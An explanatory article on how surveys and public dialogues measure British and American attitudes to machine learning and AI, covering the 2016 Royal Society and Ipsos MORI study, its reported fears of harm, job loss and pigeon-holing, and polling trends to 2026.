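# Public attitudes toward automation by machine learning: expected benefits and fears of harm, job loss and over-reliance

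## What are people being asked about, and how are their attitudes measured?

Public attitudes toward automation by machine learning are the hopes and fears that people outside the field have about computers taking over work that used to need human judgement, such as reading a cancer scan, driving a car or assessing a claim for welfare benefits. In 2016 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, commissioned the polling firm Ipsos MORI to study what the British public knew and thought about the technology. Hardly anyone had looked into this before, according to Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017). Governments, charities and universities now poll on it regularly, and their headline figures often seem to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what respondents thought the question was about and how pollsters asked it.

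### Written rules and learned patterns

Machine learning is a way of programming in which a system finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or decide, instead of following rules that someone wrote out step by step. To check bank card payments for fraud without machine learning, for example, a programmer might write a rule to hold any payment above £1,000 made abroad. The computer then holds every such payment, whether a thief or a holidaymaker made it, until someone rewrites the rule. With machine learning, the bank gives a program the records of millions of past payments, each marked as genuine or fraudulent. The program adjusts the weight it gives to the amount, the hour, the shop and the distance from the last purchase until its scores separate the two kinds of payment as well as they can. It then scores new payments in the same way. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and it can be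 hard to explain why a particular payment scored high. If bank staff marked past payments wrongly, the program learns their mistakes.

Automation means handing all or part of a task from a person to a machine, and it comes in degrees. A bank's fraud-detection program may only inform a clerk by showing a fraud score, it may recommend that the clerk hold the payment, or it may decide by itself and block the card before anyone has looked. In the first two cases the clerk formally makes the decision, but a clerk who has four hundred alerts to clear and habitually clicks "accept" is in effect leaving it to the machine.

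Pollsters rarely define what they are asking about, and the definitions they do give differ. Ipsos MORI told respondents that machine learning lets computers make recommendations and decisions "on their own", a definition that assumes a high degree of automation. Most later surveys ask about artificial intelligence (AI), a wider and vaguer term. *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, describes AI as something that learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, includes complex tasks, autonomous action and the generation of text and images in its definition. People who hold the same views can therefore give opposite answers because one pictures speech recognition and another pictures a machine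 acting alone.

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a Substack post by secondraven, provides some direct evidence of this. It repeated a national poll with 500 American adults, used AI-assisted interviews to find out what they had in mind when they answered, and concluded that they had not been judging the same "AI". This is a small study on a blog, but it supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier decision to ask about specific uses instead of AI in general. Modhvadia's slides, *How do people feel about AI?*, describe a drawback of that approach. The institute's first survey covered 17 uses, and each respondent saw only some of them to keep the questionnaire manageable, which left few answers from small groups such as ethnic minorities. The second survey covered eight uses and asked everyone about all of them.

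### How far a survey can be off

A survey can measure how many people hold a view if its respondents are chosen at random. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which lets statisticians estimate the error. Pew Research Center mails invitations to a random sample of addresses from the US Postal Service's list and asks for the adult with the next birthday, according to its *Methodology* (2026). Those who agree join a standing panel, from which Pew draws the sample for each survey.

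Suppose that a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give a certain answer. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the result will fall within roughly this distance of the true figure:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Ipsos MORI held 978 interviews in 2016. For an answer that half the respondents gave, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 978) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points, so the share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 53%. Halving that margin would take four times as many interviews, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of interviews.

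The formula assumes that every respondent counts equally, but pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that are underrepresented among respondents. This makes the estimate less precise because it depends more heavily on fewer people's answers. For the 1,669 men Pew surveyed in June 2026, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.4 points. Pew publishes 2.7, the margin for a simple random sample of about 1,300.

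Neither figure accounts for the people who never answered. Of those Pew approached to recruit its panel, 12% responded. Of these, 74% agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active by June 2026, and 86% of the active members Pew then sampled took part. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. This low rate probably doesn't invalidate the results. *GSR quota sampling guidance* (Brown, Low and colleagues, 2017), written for British government researchers, cites many studies that found only a weak link between low response and biased results. Bias arises when the people who don't take part differ from those who do on the subject of the survey. Pew weights its sample by how often people use the internet, among many other things, which should help on this subject, but it cannot weight by opinions of AI because no census records them.

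Ipsos MORI's 978 interviews warrant more caution. The firm ran them on its weekly omnibus, a survey that carries questions for several clients at once, and it describes its omnibus surveys as quota samples. In a quota sample, interviewers take whoever is willing until they have set numbers of men and women, young and old. Nobody knows any individual's chance of selection, so Brown and colleagues say such samples can have only "pseudo-measures of precision". Ipsos replies that quota samples have a good record in practice. The 3-point margin of error is still a rough guide, though it may understate the true error.

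The way interviewers reach people also matters. When the pandemic forced a long-running British attitudes tracker to move from home visits to the web, the energy department, DESNZ, judged it infeasible to compare the two sets of figures directly. Ipsos MORI interviewed people in their homes in 2016, whereas Pew and the Ada Lovelace Institute now collect well over 90% of their answers online.

### Dialogues, juries and experiments

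Surveys leave little room to ask people why they hold their views, but a public dialogue allows for this. It is a facilitated event of a day or more in which a few dozen recruited members of the public learn about a subject and discuss it. For the Royal Society, Ipsos MORI held one in London and one in Birmingham, each over a Friday evening and a full Saturday, and added shorter evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. Its recruiters approached people in the street, with quotas for age, ethnicity and social background. Participants knew very little about machine learning at first. One in Birmingham wondered whether the subject was "people learning by machines or machines actually learning". They then worked through cases such as cancer screening and driverless cars.

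If 30 out of 50 people at such an event end up disliking robot carers, it would be a mistake to report that 60% of the public dislikes them. Even a random sample of 50 people has a margin of error of 14 points either way, and people recruited on the street are not a random sample. The participants have also been listening to one another, so one eloquent nurse may have persuaded ten of the thirty. They also now know more about robot carers than the public they are supposed to represent.

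The organisers can collect participants' reasons. Several of Ipsos MORI's participants feared that machine learning would depersonalise their lives, but they meant different things by this. Some thought it would spoil experiences they valued, such as the pleasure of driving. Others doubted that a computer could treat people as individuals rather than as members of a group. A tick-box question would have combined these two complaints, which call for quite different remedies. Ipsos MORI therefore reports how strongly participants felt about a point and treats any proportions as indicative.

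In a citizens' jury, a small, demographically mixed group hears witnesses over several days and then votes on set questions. The vote shows what people concluded after hearing the arguments, which an ordinary poll cannot show. But a 12 to 6 split among eighteen jurors is closer to a guess at what the public might think if everyone had time to hear the evidence, and cannot be used as an estimate of national opinion. The result also depends a good deal on who chose the witnesses and drafted the questions.

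To learn what affects people's answers, researchers run survey experiments, in which they give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from the wording. Ipsos MORI did something similar in 2016. It asked half its sample to imagine that a computer invested their retirement savings without anyone authorising the choice, and the other half to imagine that a human adviser had to approve it. 24% felt comfortable with the first arrangement and 34% with the second. With 489 people in each half, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 6 points, so the adviser seems to have made a modest difference, though most people disliked both arrangements. By Brown and colleagues' reasoning, an experiment within a quota sample is informative only about the people in it.

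A conjoint experiment varies several things at once. For example, people choose between two screening services whose accuracy, waiting time and use of a human doctor vary at random, and their choices show how much each feature influences them. All such experiments test only features that the researchers thought of, and they record choices on a questionnaire rather than what the same people would do in a clinic.

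### Three ways of asking for an overall view

Most headlines rest on one general question, which pollsters ask in different forms. Ipsos MORI's interviewers read out a sentence in favour and a sentence against, then asked people to weigh risks against benefits on a scale from benefits "much bigger" to risks "much bigger". The public split evenly, with 29% on each side and 36% in the middle. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* also reports the balance of risks and benefits, but for AI. In June 2026, 52% of 2,055 UK adults saw more risks than benefits.

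Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% felt more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. The match with the British figure of 52% is a coincidence. People can feel more concerned than excited about something they expect to do more good than harm, as a patient might before an operation.

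Results from Pew Research Center's panel show how much the form of the question matters. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew asked 5,119 panel members in February 2026 what effect they expected AI to have. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reported that 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, a ratio of 2.5 to one. On the question about feelings, asked four months later, the concerned outnumbered the excited by nearly six to one. A sudden change of mood probably doesn't explain the difference, because the share of people more concerned than excited had stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023.

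The Ada Lovelace Institute asks people to rate how beneficial a particular use of AI is and, separately, how concerned they are about it. In its survey of late 2024, 91% thought facial recognition in policing was beneficial and 39% were concerned about it. These figures total 130%, so at least 30% must have held both views. If the survey had asked these people to weigh risks against benefits, they would have had to pick a side or choose a middle answer, where they could not be distinguished from people with no opinion. *What does the public think about AI*, GovAI's review of polling, also notes that many respondents express mixed sentiments.

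The institute calculates a net benefit score by subtracting each respondent's rating of concern from their rating of benefit. A positive average means that perceived benefit outweighs concern. Assessing cancer risk from a scan scored 1.34, and mental health chatbots scored −0.56. The score needs to be read alongside the two ratings, because someone who sees great benefit and feels great concern scores zero, as does someone who sees little benefit and feels little concern.

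A graph running from Ipsos MORI's 29% in 2016 to Pew's 52% in 2026 would mix a judgement with a feeling, Britain with the United States, machine learning with AI, and home interviews with online questionnaires. Change over time is visible only within a series that repeats its wording, and even then comparisons need care. Pew worded its question differently in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they do. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls the differences between its two surveys indicative, not conclusive, because it changed the make-up of the sample.

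### Answers from people who have barely heard of the subject

In 2016 only 9% of Ipsos MORI's respondents had heard the term "machine learning", yet 93% gave a view of its risks and benefits. They had some knowledge to draw on, since 89% knew of at least one use, such as computers that recognise speech. But most must have formed their opinion of machine learning itself during the interview, and Ipsos MORI treats their answers as first reactions.

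People's first reactions draw on the information in the question. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment within a nationally representative online survey in the United States. Respondents who read a text that framed AI as social progress supported it more than those whose text framed it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing film robots, made no difference by themselves. If a short text can shift support, the sentence that Ipsos MORI read out for each side may have contributed to the even split it found.

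In Pew's survey of summer 2023, 33% of American adults had heard a lot about AI, 56% a little and 10% nothing. Particular uses can still be almost unknown. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, 18% had heard of it and 59% were concerned. Even if everyone who had heard of it was concerned, another 41% of the public were worried about something they had just learned of from the questionnaire. Their worry deserves some weight, because it presumably draws on what they know of benefit offices and computers, and may well be how they would react to a letter saying that a machine had assessed their claim. But it is very weak evidence of how well such a system works, and the same people might think differently after a day's discussion.

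## What did the Royal Society's 2016 study find?

The Royal Society began a project on machine learning in November 2015 and wanted to know what the British public thought of uses that already existed or might arrive within five to ten years. Ipsos MORI started the fieldwork in January 2016 and published the results in April 2017. Its survey found an even split between people who saw more benefit and people who saw more risk, but opinions varied widely from one use to another. In the discussions that followed, participants wanted to know who would use the technology, for what purpose, and what would happen if it made a mistake, but showed little interest in how it works.

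### Who took part

Interviewers spoke to 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes between 22 January and 8 February 2016. In March, 28 people in London and 27 in Birmingham attended the two-part dialogues. Another ten joined the evening group in Oxford, for which recruiters sought people at ease with technology. Eight joined the one in Huddersfield, for which recruiters sought people who relied heavily on the health service, employment support and similar services.

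After these events, 244 people signed up for an online community, with forums and questionnaires that ran for five weeks spread over three months. All were volunteers, most came through a recruitment company, and only 26 were under 35. Ipsos MORI used the community largely to explore worries in more detail, so its results are poor evidence of how people balance hopes against fears.

The survey covered eight uses of machine learning and the dialogues covered eight fields, but these only partly overlapped. Both included driverless vehicles and robots in social care. On health, interviewers asked about computers that analyse medical records, while dialogue participants discussed cancer screening and detecting illness from a person's voice. On crime, interviewers asked about facial recognition, while participants discussed predicting where crimes will happen. Only the survey covered military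 robots, and only the dialogues covered education and poetry.

### Verdicts on eight uses

Of the 9% of respondents who had heard the term "machine learning", a quarter knew nothing more about it. Interviewers then read out a definition and a list of uses, and asked respondents whether they had heard of each use and whether they thought its benefits or its risks were bigger.

| Use | Had heard of it | More benefit | Equal | More risk |
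|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on CCTV to catch criminals | 73% | 61% | 18% | 15% |
| Recognising speech and answering questions | 76% | 54% | 27% | 13% |
| Analysing medical records to help with diagnosis | 47% | 40% | 23% | 30% |
| Home robots, for example to help care for older people | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Driverless vehicles | 75% | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Websites and advertisements chosen from browsing habits | 66% | 24% | 40% | 28% |
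| Military robots that make their own decisions | 44% | 22% | 23% | 48% |
| Investing in the stock market | 30% | 18% | 31% | 41% |

The remaining respondents answered "don't know". Familiarity does not explain the order. Three quarters of respondents had heard of driverless vehicles, and about as many had heard of speech recognition, yet they judged the two in opposite ways. Fewer than half had heard of computers that help with diagnosis, but more respondents saw benefit in them than risk.

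Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be chance. When a share *a* of *n* people gives one answer and a share *b* gives another, the 95% margin on the gap between them is roughly:

1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*)

For diagnosis, 40% of respondents thought the benefits were greater and 30% thought the risks were. The margin of error on this 10-point lead is about 5 points, so the lead is probably real, though margins of error are less reliable for quota samples. For tailored advertising, risk led by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error of 4.5 points. Ipsos MORI lists advertising among the uses whose risks people thought greater, but by far the most common answer was that risks and benefits were equal.

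Men were more likely than women to see more benefit than risk in machine learning in general (36% against 22%). The gap was wider between people with degrees (37%) and people with no qualifications (19%), and between the highest social grades (40%) and the lowest (21%). But the highest grades were more wary of military robots, where 56% of them saw more risk than benefit, compared with 37% of the lowest.

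Only 8% of respondents thought the government should act against machine learning, for example by passing laws to discourage research. Another 34% wanted the government to fund research, 37% preferred to leave development to private companies under rules, and 12% preferred to leave it to them without rules. Asked who should bear most responsibility when machine learning goes wrong, 32% named the organisation using the machine, 20% the manufacturer and 3% the machine itself.

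### Four fears

Ipsos MORI sorted the worries it heard in the dialogues under four first-person labels: this technology could harm me, replace me, depersonalise me and my experiences, or restrict me.

Participants who worried about harm thought mainly of injuries from driverless cars or medical mistakes. They wanted the cars to pass tests on icy roads, in heavy rain and with objects appearing suddenly in front of them. They usually wanted an experienced consultant to check any diagnosis. Film recommendations worried them much less, because a bad one would matter little. Some noticed that a system that learns from experience must make mistakes, and a Londoner asked how a car could learn to deal with an accident without having one. Another Londoner had lost faith in the technology because of the autocorrect on her phone.

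Participants feared that machine learning would replace both jobs and skills. They remembered what automation had done to car factories and thought machine learning could spread much further because it has uses in so many trades. One person in Oxford pointed out that a mortgage adviser already types a customer's details into a program and reads out the options it returns, which is a short step from doing without the adviser.

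Others worried about deskilling, which means losing a skill by letting a machine do the work. They no longer read maps or memorised phone numbers, and they suspected that doctors and pharmacists were becoming similarly dependent on computers. They also feared that people would stop questioning what they were told and be helpless if the technology broke down.

Participants feared depersonalisation in activities they enjoyed and in services they needed. A participant in Birmingham, who said that poetry had saved them, was dismayed at the thought of a machine writing it. One group imagined that instead of seeing the family doctor, patients would go to a room with a computer, type in their symptoms and receive a diagnosis. More cautious participants expected this to happen gradually, with companies first selling the technology as an improvement to an experience and later using it to take the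 experience over.

### The fear of being pigeon-holed

Participants who thought machine learning could restrict them mostly thought so because they doubted it would work. They argued that human beings are too varied and changeable for a machine to predict. They expected it to rely instead on generalisations about people who resembled them, which would determine what they were offered or allowed to do.

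An Oxford participant said that if a computer wrongly classified someone as depressed from their voice, the label could affect their career and driving licence. A London participant imagined an education system that used data on children to assign each of them a course and a future career. One in Birmingham wondered whether a patient might be refused a liver transplant because her fridge had recorded that she always kept alcohol in it. Participants also feared that a district marked as a crime hotspot would decline as people moved away, and that police officers would feel entitled to target whole groups. A milder version of the same worry was that people who read only the books a website recommended would never find out what else they might like.

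The Royal Society's *Machine Learning* (2017), the main report of the project, explains how such mislabelling can happen. An employer might train a program on old job applications that its staff had rejected or shortlisted. If the staff favoured men, even without realising it, the program will probably learn to associate being a man with success and favour men too. Removing gender from the data may not fix this, because other details can stand in for what was removed. For example, an applicant's address, occupation and parents' birthplaces may together predict race well.

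Participants had good reason to worry about wrong labels, but they were probably wrong to think that only bad predictions cause problems. The Royal Society cites research that used people's Facebook "likes" to predict their sexual orientation, ethnicity and political views. In November 2016 the insurer Admiral announced a plan to analyse the Facebook posts of customers aged 17 to 21 to judge how safely they would drive, but Facebook blocked it. Better accuracy would address the worry about wrong labels, but a prediction can be right about a group and still seem unfair to its members. If older borrowers defaulted more often, a lender that rejected them for their age would be using an accurate pattern, and many people would still call it discrimination.

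Participants also disagreed about whether prediction restricts people. Some thought it narrowed their horizons, while others found it convenient. A Birmingham participant who liked books on architecture compared online recommendations to looking along the shelves of a shop. Participants' views seem to have depended on whether they could ignore the machine. Everyone approved of banks using algorithms to catch fraud. Most disliked the idea of a bank warning them not to spend when their balance was low, and one in Oxford said they would have bought shoes despite the warning, "just to spite it". Some suspected that the warnings would eventually become a ban.

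### Three benefits

In its summary Ipsos MORI announces four kinds of benefit but lists only three: good for individuals and society, saved time, and better choices.

Participants' broadest hope was based on the amount of data a machine can handle. They thought it would find patterns that people miss and make fewer mistakes than people who are tired, emotional or prejudiced. They were especially interested in how this could help overstretched public services. For example, police forces could put officers on duty when crime was most likely, and schools could identify pupils at risk of ending up without work or training. One London participant said parents would take such a warning better from data than from a teacher. Some participants also hoped for help with population growth and climate change.

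Participants hoped machine learning would save workers time, but feared that the same ability would let it replace them. A machine that took over paperwork could give nurses more time with patients and teachers more time with pupils, or end 70-hour weeks. Participants thought that whether it also eliminated jobs depended on the employer. They wanted businesses to use the technology to serve customers better, not just to cut costs.

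Participants took better choice to mean being treated as an individual, which those who feared pigeon-holing thought a machine could not do. Their views depended on what they were comparing the machine with. In education, many felt that schools already treated a class of thirty as if they all learned in the same way, so even a rough grouping by ability or interest looked like an improvement. In mental health, most expected a machine to generalise where a professional would listen. But one woman in Birmingham, who had seen three or four psychologists before she got a diagnosis, thought a computer could have made it much faster.

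Participants identified risks more easily than benefits, spent longer on the risks, and tended to describe the benefits in general terms. That doesn't mean they thought the risks were greater. In health, their support for machine-assisted diagnosis was at least as strong as their worry about losing contact with a doctor.

### Five tests before any weighing

Before they compared risks and benefits, participants asked whether they liked a use of machine learning in principle. Ipsos MORI found that they considered five things: the intention behind the use, who would benefit, whether machine learning was necessary, whether it was appropriate, and whether the machine would decide by itself.

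Participants were critical of the intention behind tailored advertising, which many saw as a way of getting them to spend more. Some also worried about its effect on vulnerable people. They often objected to marketing in general and scarcely noticed that machine learning was involved. They viewed supermarket loyalty cards more favourably, since these gave them money off things they wanted. Participants responded well to personalised learning because it could benefit pupils everywhere, whereas driverless cars might at first be available only to a few.

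Participants generally saw little point in having a machine write poetry, which people had done well for centuries. Facilitators showed them a video with a poem by an algorithm and one by Gertrude Stein, without saying which was which. The facilitators had picked an abstract Stein poem that would seem less human, and most participants thought a person had written the algorithm's poem. Some didn't mind who had written a poem as long as they enjoyed it.

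Participants disagreed about when robots were appropriate in social care. They could accept a robot that lifted people or did the chores, if this gave human carers more time to talk. Many did not want it to replace the carer's company, and some thought it undignified for a robot to help someone wash or use the toilet. Others argued that if an older person's real alternative was a hurried carer a few times a week, it might be immoral to withhold a robot that did the job well.

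Participants' views on whether a machine should decide by itself depended on how serious a mistake would be. In health, they insisted that a human doctor must review the diagnosis, decide the treatment and tell the patient. Their reasons included accuracy and comfort, and a Londoner added that "you need someone to blame when it goes wrong". This fits the survey's finding that almost nobody blames the machine.

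These tests overlapped, and people gave them different weights. Ipsos MORI drew them out of the discussions afterwards, so they are best read as a summary of people's reasons, not a checklist that participants worked through.

### The chart of social risk and social value

Facilitators then asked participants to place each use on a chart of social value against social risk. Health diagnosis was the most widely supported use, rated high in value and low in risk. Participants rated driverless cars the riskiest but also saw value in them, especially for people who cannot drive. Poetry ranked lowest in both risk and value. In general, people saw more danger in machines that move in the physical world than in software that chooses a lesson or an advertisement. A mistaken diagnosis could also be very serious, but participants trusted doctors to catch it.

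Participants held driverless cars to a much higher standard than human drivers. The Birmingham group compared a year in which human drivers caused 1,000 deaths with a year in which everyone travelled in driverless cars and malfunctions caused 500. Many participants still thought driverless cars would be worth pursuing only if they caused no accidents at all. Some of the resistance was practical, because one participant had persuaded others that the most dangerous years would be those when human drivers and driverless cars shared the road.

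The positions on the published chart are less exact than they look, because Ipsos MORI reviewed the discussions and charts from the different workshops and judged where the groups broadly agreed. The online community scored applications out of ten for risk and usefulness, and ranked breast cancer diagnosis as the most useful, with driverless cars and predictive policing tied for last. But its members often explained a low usefulness score by pointing to a risk, so some of the apparent link between usefulness and safety may come from people giving the same opinion twice.

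### How the design shaped the answers

Two sentences introduced the survey's general question. The favourable one gave diagnosing diseases and running public transport more efficiently as examples of what computers could add, and the unfavourable one warned of dangers when a computer makes a decision instead of a person. Interviewers asked about the eight uses one by one straight afterwards. Respondents therefore judged diagnosis soon after hearing it described as a benefit, and "robots which can make their own decisions" soon after hearing computer decisions described as a danger.

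The descriptions of the uses also differed in how clearly they stated a purpose. Facial recognition was there "to catch criminals", and computers would "help" diagnose patients, but the item on driverless vehicles mentioned no purpose, such as fewer accidents or independence for disabled people. This difference in wording may explain some of the 34-point difference between facial recognition and driverless vehicles in the share of respondents seeing more benefit. The size of the effect is unknown because Ipsos MORI did not try other wordings on part of the sample, as it did for the question about retirement savings.

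In the dialogues, the information facilitators supplied probably mattered even more. For health, they described a Stanford University project on breast cancer. Doctors had judged a patient's outlook from three features of the tumour under a microscope. The Stanford program measured 6,642 features, analysed the images better than people did, and found features that nobody had known to be useful. According to Ipsos MORI, this example was crucial in convincing many participants that machine learning could work at all.

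The Stanford program predicted outcomes for patients who already had cancer, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis. It did not show that a machine could find cancer in people who might be healthy, or that hospitals could use one safely. Participants nevertheless treated diagnosis as a proven use and rated its risk on that basis.

When the subject was crime, by contrast, facilitators explained how an image-tagging program trained mostly on photographs of white people would mislabel other faces. Participants then doubted the accuracy of predictive policing and worried about racial profiling. They might have done so anyway, since many had raised the danger of wrong labels unprompted. But a group that heard about a success in medicine and a failure in image recognition could be expected to trust machines more in hospitals than in police stations. A fairer comparison would have given participants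 an example of a success and a failure for each use.

The most obvious mismatch in the results is that facial recognition came first in the survey and diagnosis came first in the dialogues. This does not necessarily mean that discussion changed people's priorities, because the dialogues had no case study on facial recognition and participants could not rank it. The health questions also differed, and a program that searches medical records raises privacy worries that a program for examining tumours does not. The study therefore cannot show whether the public would have remained enthusiastic about facial recognition after a day's discussion.

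Participants often brought up employment spontaneously. The Royal Society confirms that facilitators did not introduce the subject, and Ipsos MORI lists it among those the exercise did not cover in detail, along with robotics, drones and automated decisions by government. People of all ages and social backgrounds raised it, and some were thinking of their own jobs. Because nobody had prompted them, this is better evidence that the fear of losing jobs was on people's minds than a high score on a direct question would have been. The survey had no question about this fear, so the study does not show how many people in Britain shared it. Participants also worried about unemployment without hearing any evidence on how likely it was.

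The Royal Society concluded that participants were concerned less with whether to use machine learning than with how to use it for the public good. The survey gives this some support, since few respondents wanted the government to discourage the technology. But the dialogues asked people to judge a series of possible uses one by one, which favours conditional answers over outright rejection. Some participants had also concluded that the spread of machine learning was inevitable, so they may have accepted it without wanting it.

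### The 2017 supplement on young adults

In October 2017 the Royal Society published a follow-up dialogue with people aged 18 to 29, whom it called "digital natives". According to Smith and Hamlyn (2020) in *Young people's awareness and attitudes to machine learning*, these young adults were generally more familiar with machine learning than the wider public and more positive about its benefits in everyday life. The research was qualitative, so it could not measure the size of these differences.

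In 2016 the Royal Society paid for survey questions to pupils aged 14 to 18 at state-funded schools in England. Smith and Hamlyn report that 67% of the pupils had heard of computers that analyse medical records to help with diagnosis. Among the adults and older teenagers whom Ipsos MORI interviewed that year, 47% had. For computers used in stock market investment, the figures were 48% of pupils and 30% of the Ipsos MORI group. The pupils answered online and the others face to face, which may account for part of the gap. Although 78% of the pupils had heard of driverless vehicles, only 23% trusted a machine to control a car they were travelling in.

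## Has the public grown more worried since 2016, and who worries most?

No pollster has asked the public the same question throughout the years since 2016. Pew's American series starts in 2021, and the British ones start in late 2022 or 2023. All of them show more worry now than when they began. In the United States, most of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. In Britain, the increase was slower and may still be continuing.

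The closest match to the Royal Society's 2016 question comes from the UK's official statistics office. In June 2026, ONS (2026) asked 3,510 adults in Great Britain whether AI brings more risks, more benefits or equal amounts of both. Of these, 38% saw more risks, 13% saw more benefits and 43% chose "equal". In 2016, 29% of Ipsos MORI's respondents saw more risks, 29% saw more benefits and 36% were in the middle. The middle groups are similar in size, but the share who saw more benefits was less than half as large in 2026. The two questions named different technologies, and Ipsos MORI's interviewers first read out an argument for each side, so the comparison suggests a decline but does not measure it.

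### A sudden rise in the United States

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give six years of answers to Pew's question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. These are the percentages who felt more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
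| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. The question was worded differently in 2021, but that cannot explain the rise in concern. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the new wording for every survey from December 2022 onwards, and the 14-point jump came after that.

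Overall concern has barely changed since 2023 because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. If 500 people in an age group answer each survey, the margin of error on the change between two surveys is about 6 points, and weighting makes it larger. The rise among the under-30s is about twice that 6-point margin, and it continued in both of the last two years. They were the least worried age group in 2021, and now only the over-65s are more worried.

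Expectations for the future are similar. In February 2026, 40% of Pew Research Center's respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 16% expected a positive one, 31% expected an equal mixture and 13% were not sure. They were less pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally, which 23% expected to be positive and 31% negative. Adults under 30 were again the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Of all respondents, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

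Other American pollsters agree on the direction. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys that worded the question differently and found more negative than positive views in every one. The wording mainly affected the number of positive answers. Many people chose a middle option when a survey offered one, leaving only 9% positive in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that a majority held this view in a September 2026 survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more people expected AI to do harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

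### A slower rise in Britain

British pollsters disagree about how many people are worried about AI, but agree that the share is growing. King's College London found that the share of UK adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. If the earlier survey was about as large as the later one, chance alone could produce a 3-point change, so a 4-point change is only just convincing by itself.

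The share of ONS respondents who saw more risks than benefits rose much more steeply, from 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. That is still 14 points below the King's College London figure for the same month, probably because ONS respondents could call risks and benefits equal, and 43% did. In the King's survey, the two opposing answers add up to 86%, so few people can have answered anything else.

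Part of the ONS increase may come from a change in the question. Between August 2024 and June 2026, ONS added self-driving vehicles to the examples in the definition of AI it shows respondents. British respondents rate these vehicles worse than almost any other use of AI, so mentioning them could have made AI as a whole seem riskier. ONS also asks whether AI will benefit respondents personally, and the definition shown with that question stayed the same between August 2025 and June 2026. The share who disagreed rose from 20% to 27% over that period. It had been 14% in November 2023.

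In ONS surveys, the share of people who agreed that AI would benefit them hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, going from 38% to 36%, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. On the question about risks and benefits, "don't know" answers fell from 12% to 5%. ONS interviews different people each time, so its surveys can't track how individuals' views changed. The simplest explanation is that many people without a view formed one, usually an unfavourable one.

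In a separate Ipsos series, the share of Britons who thought "products and services using AI" had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026 (*The British reserve*, 2026). The UK's technology department started its own survey in November 2025 and so far has only one year of results, which cannot show a trend (DSIT, 2026).

### Eight uses rated twice over

All these questions are about AI in general, but the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asked about each use separately. They first surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, just before ChatGPT became widely known, and repeated the survey two years later.

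For the second survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute used a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) had recruited at random. The institute invited 5,650 panel members between 25 October and 24 November 2024, and 3,513 (62%) took part. Most answered online, but 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk answered by telephone. The institute included extra people with low incomes, with few digital skills, and from Black and Asian backgrounds so that these groups would be large enough to analyse, then weighted the results to match the UK population.

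Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each use, on separate four-step scales from "not at all" to "very". The net benefit score is the benefit rating minus the concern rating, so it ranges from −3 to +3. Someone who finds driverless cars fairly beneficial and very concerning, for example, scores −1. The table gives the share who called each use very or fairly beneficial, and the share who were very or fairly concerned about it.

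| Use | Beneficial | Concerning | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 1.17 |
| General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% | 0.38 |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | −0.07 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% | negative |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | negative |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | −0.56 |

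Assessing cancer risk from a scan had the highest net score, and 86% called it beneficial. Assessing whether someone will repay a loan also had a positive score. In total, benefit outweighed concern for four of the eight uses. The results again resemble those of 2016, when diagnosis and facial recognition were popular and driverless cars were not.

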